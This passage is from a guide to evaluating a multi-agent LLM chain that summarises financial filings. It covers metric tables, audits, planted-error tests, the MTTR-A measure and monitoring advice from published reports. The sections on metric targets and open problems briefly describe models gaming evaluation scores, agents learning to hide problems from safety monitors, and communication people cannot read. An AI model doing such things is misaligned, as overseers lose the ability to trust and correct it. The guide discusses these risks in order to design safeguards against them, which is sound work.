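| Error rate | 16 failed, 0.2% | 8,000 calls | None from sampling, since it covers every call |
| Availability | 43 minutes down, 99.9% up | 43,200 minutes | None from sampling |
| Reader's accuracy | 485 right, 97% | 500 prepared figures | 95.5–98.5% |
| **Chain-level** | | | |
| Figures that fail the source check | 100 failed, 2.5% | 4,000 extracted figures | None from sampling, but the script makes mistakes |
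| Wrong final sentences | 10 wrong, 5% | 200 randomly chosen runs | 2.7–9.0% |
| Needed warnings that reach the client | 34 kept, 85% | 40 warnings found in those 200 runs | 71–93% |
| Survival rate | 60 survived, 30% | 200 planted errors | 24–37% |
| Reviewer's false alarms | 12 rejected, 6% | 200 clean copies | 3.5–10.2% |

| Metric | Data | How often | Cost | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
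| Error rate | Call logs | Continuously | Almost nothing | Whether to repair the software or raise a quota |
| Availability | Uptime monitor | Continuously | Almost nothing | Whether to arrange a backup service |
| Reader's accuracy | Old figures with known answers | Before each release | 500 reader calls | Which model to use as the reader |
| Figures that fail the source check | Filing and reader's message | Every run | A script, plus 8 hours of an employee's time a month | Whether to hold this run |
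| Wrong final sentences | Filings and final texts | Monthly | 50 hours, at 15 minutes a run | Whether clients can rely on the chain |
| Needed warnings that reach the client | Filings, messages and final texts | Monthly | A few more hours | Whether to change how agents pass on warnings |
| Survival rate | Old filings with planted errors | Before each release | 400 partial runs, including clean copies, and 7 hours of labelling | Whether to release a new version |
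| Reviewer's false alarms | The same clean copies | Before each release | Included above | Whether the reviewer is too strict |

If 5% of sentences are wrong, about 100 clients' sentences contained a mistake that month, with an interval from about 55 to 180, even though the standard metrics would give no reason for concern. If six of the ten wrong sentences in the audit each lacked one of the six missing warnings, the firm should start by improving how agents pass on warnings, because a better reader wouldn't fix those sentences.

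The live source check, the monthly audit and the tests before release serve different purposes. A live check has to use little compute and work without a reference answer. It can stop one bad run, but its failure count doesn't measure how often the final text is wrong. The audit measures that, provided the employee chooses runs at random instead of concentrating on suspicious ones. Tests on old filings let the firm compare two versions before any client sees them, but may miss problems that appear only in new filings.

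A model judge could reduce the cost of the audit. The re-score of the travel study used 5,757 judge calls and cost $2.71, or about 0.05 cents a call. At that price, the firm could judge all 2,000 runs for about a dollar, although long filings would cost more to read. The firm could estimate the judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with the employee's labels. However, ten bad runs are too few to estimate its sensitivity. If the judge caught seven of them, the 95% interval would be 40–89%, so the firm would have to add failures from earlier months.

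The firm should report each row separately. If it averaged them into a single score, the excellent error rate and availability would hide the wrong sentences, and nobody would know what to repair. The firm should also put the date and the versions of the model, prompt and judge beside each result, so that a change in the judge doesn't look like a change in the chain.

### When a metric becomes a target

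People and models can improve a score without improving the work. If the firm rewards a low survival rate, the writer can leave out every figure that might be wrong. If it rewards warnings that reach the client, the writer can attach a warning to everything.

The firm should report each target with a figure that would get worse if someone used a shortcut to improve the target. It should report survival with the correction rate and the share of needed claims in the final text, detection with false alarms, and preserved warnings with unjustified ones. A low rate of wrong sentences is more informative if the firm also reports how many filings the chain declined to handle.

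Models can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent that adapts to a judge's scores, or whose model learns from them, comes under pressure to do whatever the judge rewards. They recommend that no training reward use the scores from safety and legibility monitors or the content of agents' messages. Otherwise agents may learn to hide problems from the monitors. The firm could also keep some planted errors secret and replace them regularly, so that nobody tunes the prompts to a fixed set.

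### MTTR-A and the speed of recovery

Availability has a companion measure, mean time to recovery, which records how long engineers take to restore a service after a failure. A version for agents' reasoning comes from Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*. It averages the time between the detection of a fault and the return to coherent operation:

MTTR-A = sum of (time of recovery − time of detection) / number of recoveries

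A related figure, the normalised recovery ratio, compares this with the mean time between faults:

normalised recovery ratio = 1 − MTTR-A / mean time between faults

To test these measures, Or built a small simulation in LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows. In each of 200 runs, a program searched a collection of news articles and compared the best match with the query. It declared a fault when their similarity was below 0.6, and sometimes declared one at random. It then chose one of four responses, each with a simulated delay.

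| Response | Median recovery time |
|---|---|
| Retry the tool | 4.46 seconds |
| Make a new plan | 5.94 seconds |
| Return to an earlier state | 6.99 seconds |
| Ask a person to approve | 12.22 seconds |

The overall median was 6.21 seconds. These times reflect the delays in the simulation, so they don't show how long real agents take to recover from faulty reasoning. Few people could read a filing and approve a correction in 12 seconds. The fault test was also a weak check for reasoning errors, since a search can return a closely matching article that is false.

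The mean time between faults was 6.73 seconds and the mean correction time was 6.21 seconds, which gives a ratio of 1 − 6.21 / 6.73, or about 0.08. The paper mistakenly concludes that about 8% of the running time went on correction. Its own proof shows that the ratio is a lower bound on the share of time the system works properly. By the paper's formula, that share was 6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21), or 52%, so correction took up the other 48%. If the 6.73 seconds ran from the start of one fault to the start of the next, as the paper's algorithm suggests, correction took up 92%.

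The larger problem for the firm is that MTTR-A leaves out faults nobody detects. The misread 98 would not change it, however long the client believed the number. Better detection can even make the figure worse. Suppose a chain has 100 faults and detects 20, fixing each in 6 seconds, so MTTR-A is 6 seconds. If a new check detects another 60, and an employee takes ten minutes to correct each one, MTTR-A rises to about seven and a half minutes, although the firm now corrects 80 faults instead of 20.

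The measure can still be useful for errors that trigger an alarm. The firm could track how long a run waits after it fails the source check, and hire or train another reviewer if the queue grows. It should report the share of faults detected beside the recovery time, and also measure recovery time from when the error enters the chain. If no one discovers the 98 until they see next year's filing, this second recovery time is a year.

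### Testing a composed system

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote two reports on assessing such systems as a whole. The first, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, came out in July 2025 and covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent. It organises its advice around validity, which requires an assessment to measure what it claims to measure, give consistent results, match what happens in the real world and produce findings that people can use. The travel study's original judge did not measure what it claimed to measure, and a survival rate based on unrealistic errors would not match what happens in the real world.

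No single test meets all of these conditions, so the 2025 report recommends combining simulations, data from real operation, comparisons with a baseline and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Confidence should grow as different methods support the same conclusion. For example, if the firm's planted errors and its monthly audit both show that warnings disappear at the writer, the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone. The report also recommends testing in stages, so that early failures can do little harm.

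In the second report, published in August 2026, Reid and colleagues recommend testing the agents in the configuration the organisation will deploy, with their real infrastructure. The agents should interact for several rounds, because some failures take time to appear. Testing can start in an isolated environment with few agents and few permitted actions. Testers should then introduce faults wherever parts of the system meet, such as an unavailable agent, a late reply, a damaged message or two tools that contradict each other, and record whether the system contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers. The firm's altered figures cover only one of these faults.

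Once the system is running, a fixed rule or a separate model can flag anomalies at each handoff, and another check can compare the final output with the original request. If a model does the checking, Reid and colleagues suggest using a different model from the ones the agents use, so that it is less likely to make the same mistakes.

### Testing the people who check

Human reviewers also miss errors, especially when agents produce more than the reviewers can read. People come to trust automated output, and repeated requests for approval wear them down. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often they reject or escalate one. If the workload exceeds the limit, the system should slow down or the organisation should add reviewers.

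They also recommend planting known errors in the stream of work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Suppose the firm's employee catches 45 of 50 planted errors when she has plenty of time, but only 30 of 50 on a normal day. Her sensitivity is 90% in the first case and 60% in the second. If the monthly audit takes place under normal conditions, its 5% rate of wrong sentences is probably too low. Assuming she never rejects a correct sentence, the corrected estimate is 0.05 / 0.60, or 8.3%.

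Another test is to give reviewers the records of a completed run and ask them to reconstruct what happened, which evidence the agents used and where someone could have stepped in. The firm can measure how accurate their accounts are, how long they take and which handoffs they miss. If an employee can't explain from the full trace how a 22.5% rise reached the client, the firm needs clearer records or better tools for searching them.

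### Problems that remain open

Reid and colleagues describe evaluating multi-agent systems as an open problem, even when one organisation controls every agent. Deciding where the system ends is hard because agents and the links between them may change during use, and agents' actions alter the environment they share. Agents also adapt to one another, so last month's test results may no longer describe their behaviour. The number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of agents, and identical starting conditions can produce different outcomes, so testers need many repetitions. Most tests use simplified simulations that differ greatly from the systems people deploy.

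This makes the system hard to approve, because conventional risk assessment starts with a list of the activities a system will perform, and nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent. Organisations often respond by restricting the agent to a narrow task, as the investment firm has done. Reid and colleagues raise two alternatives. The agent could submit each plan for approval, or it could earn wider responsibilities over time, as an apprentice does. They note that the comparison is limited because nobody can hold an AI system answerable for its mistakes.

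Two other problems affect the data that evaluators can use. Training may push models to reason and communicate in ways that are more efficient but that people can't read. Evidence about real failures is also still scarce, because public databases mostly contain incidents that caused visible harm after deployment, and organisations have little incentive to publish the subtler failures they find internally. Even if the investment firm discovers the nine-month footnote problem, other firms will probably have to find it themselves.
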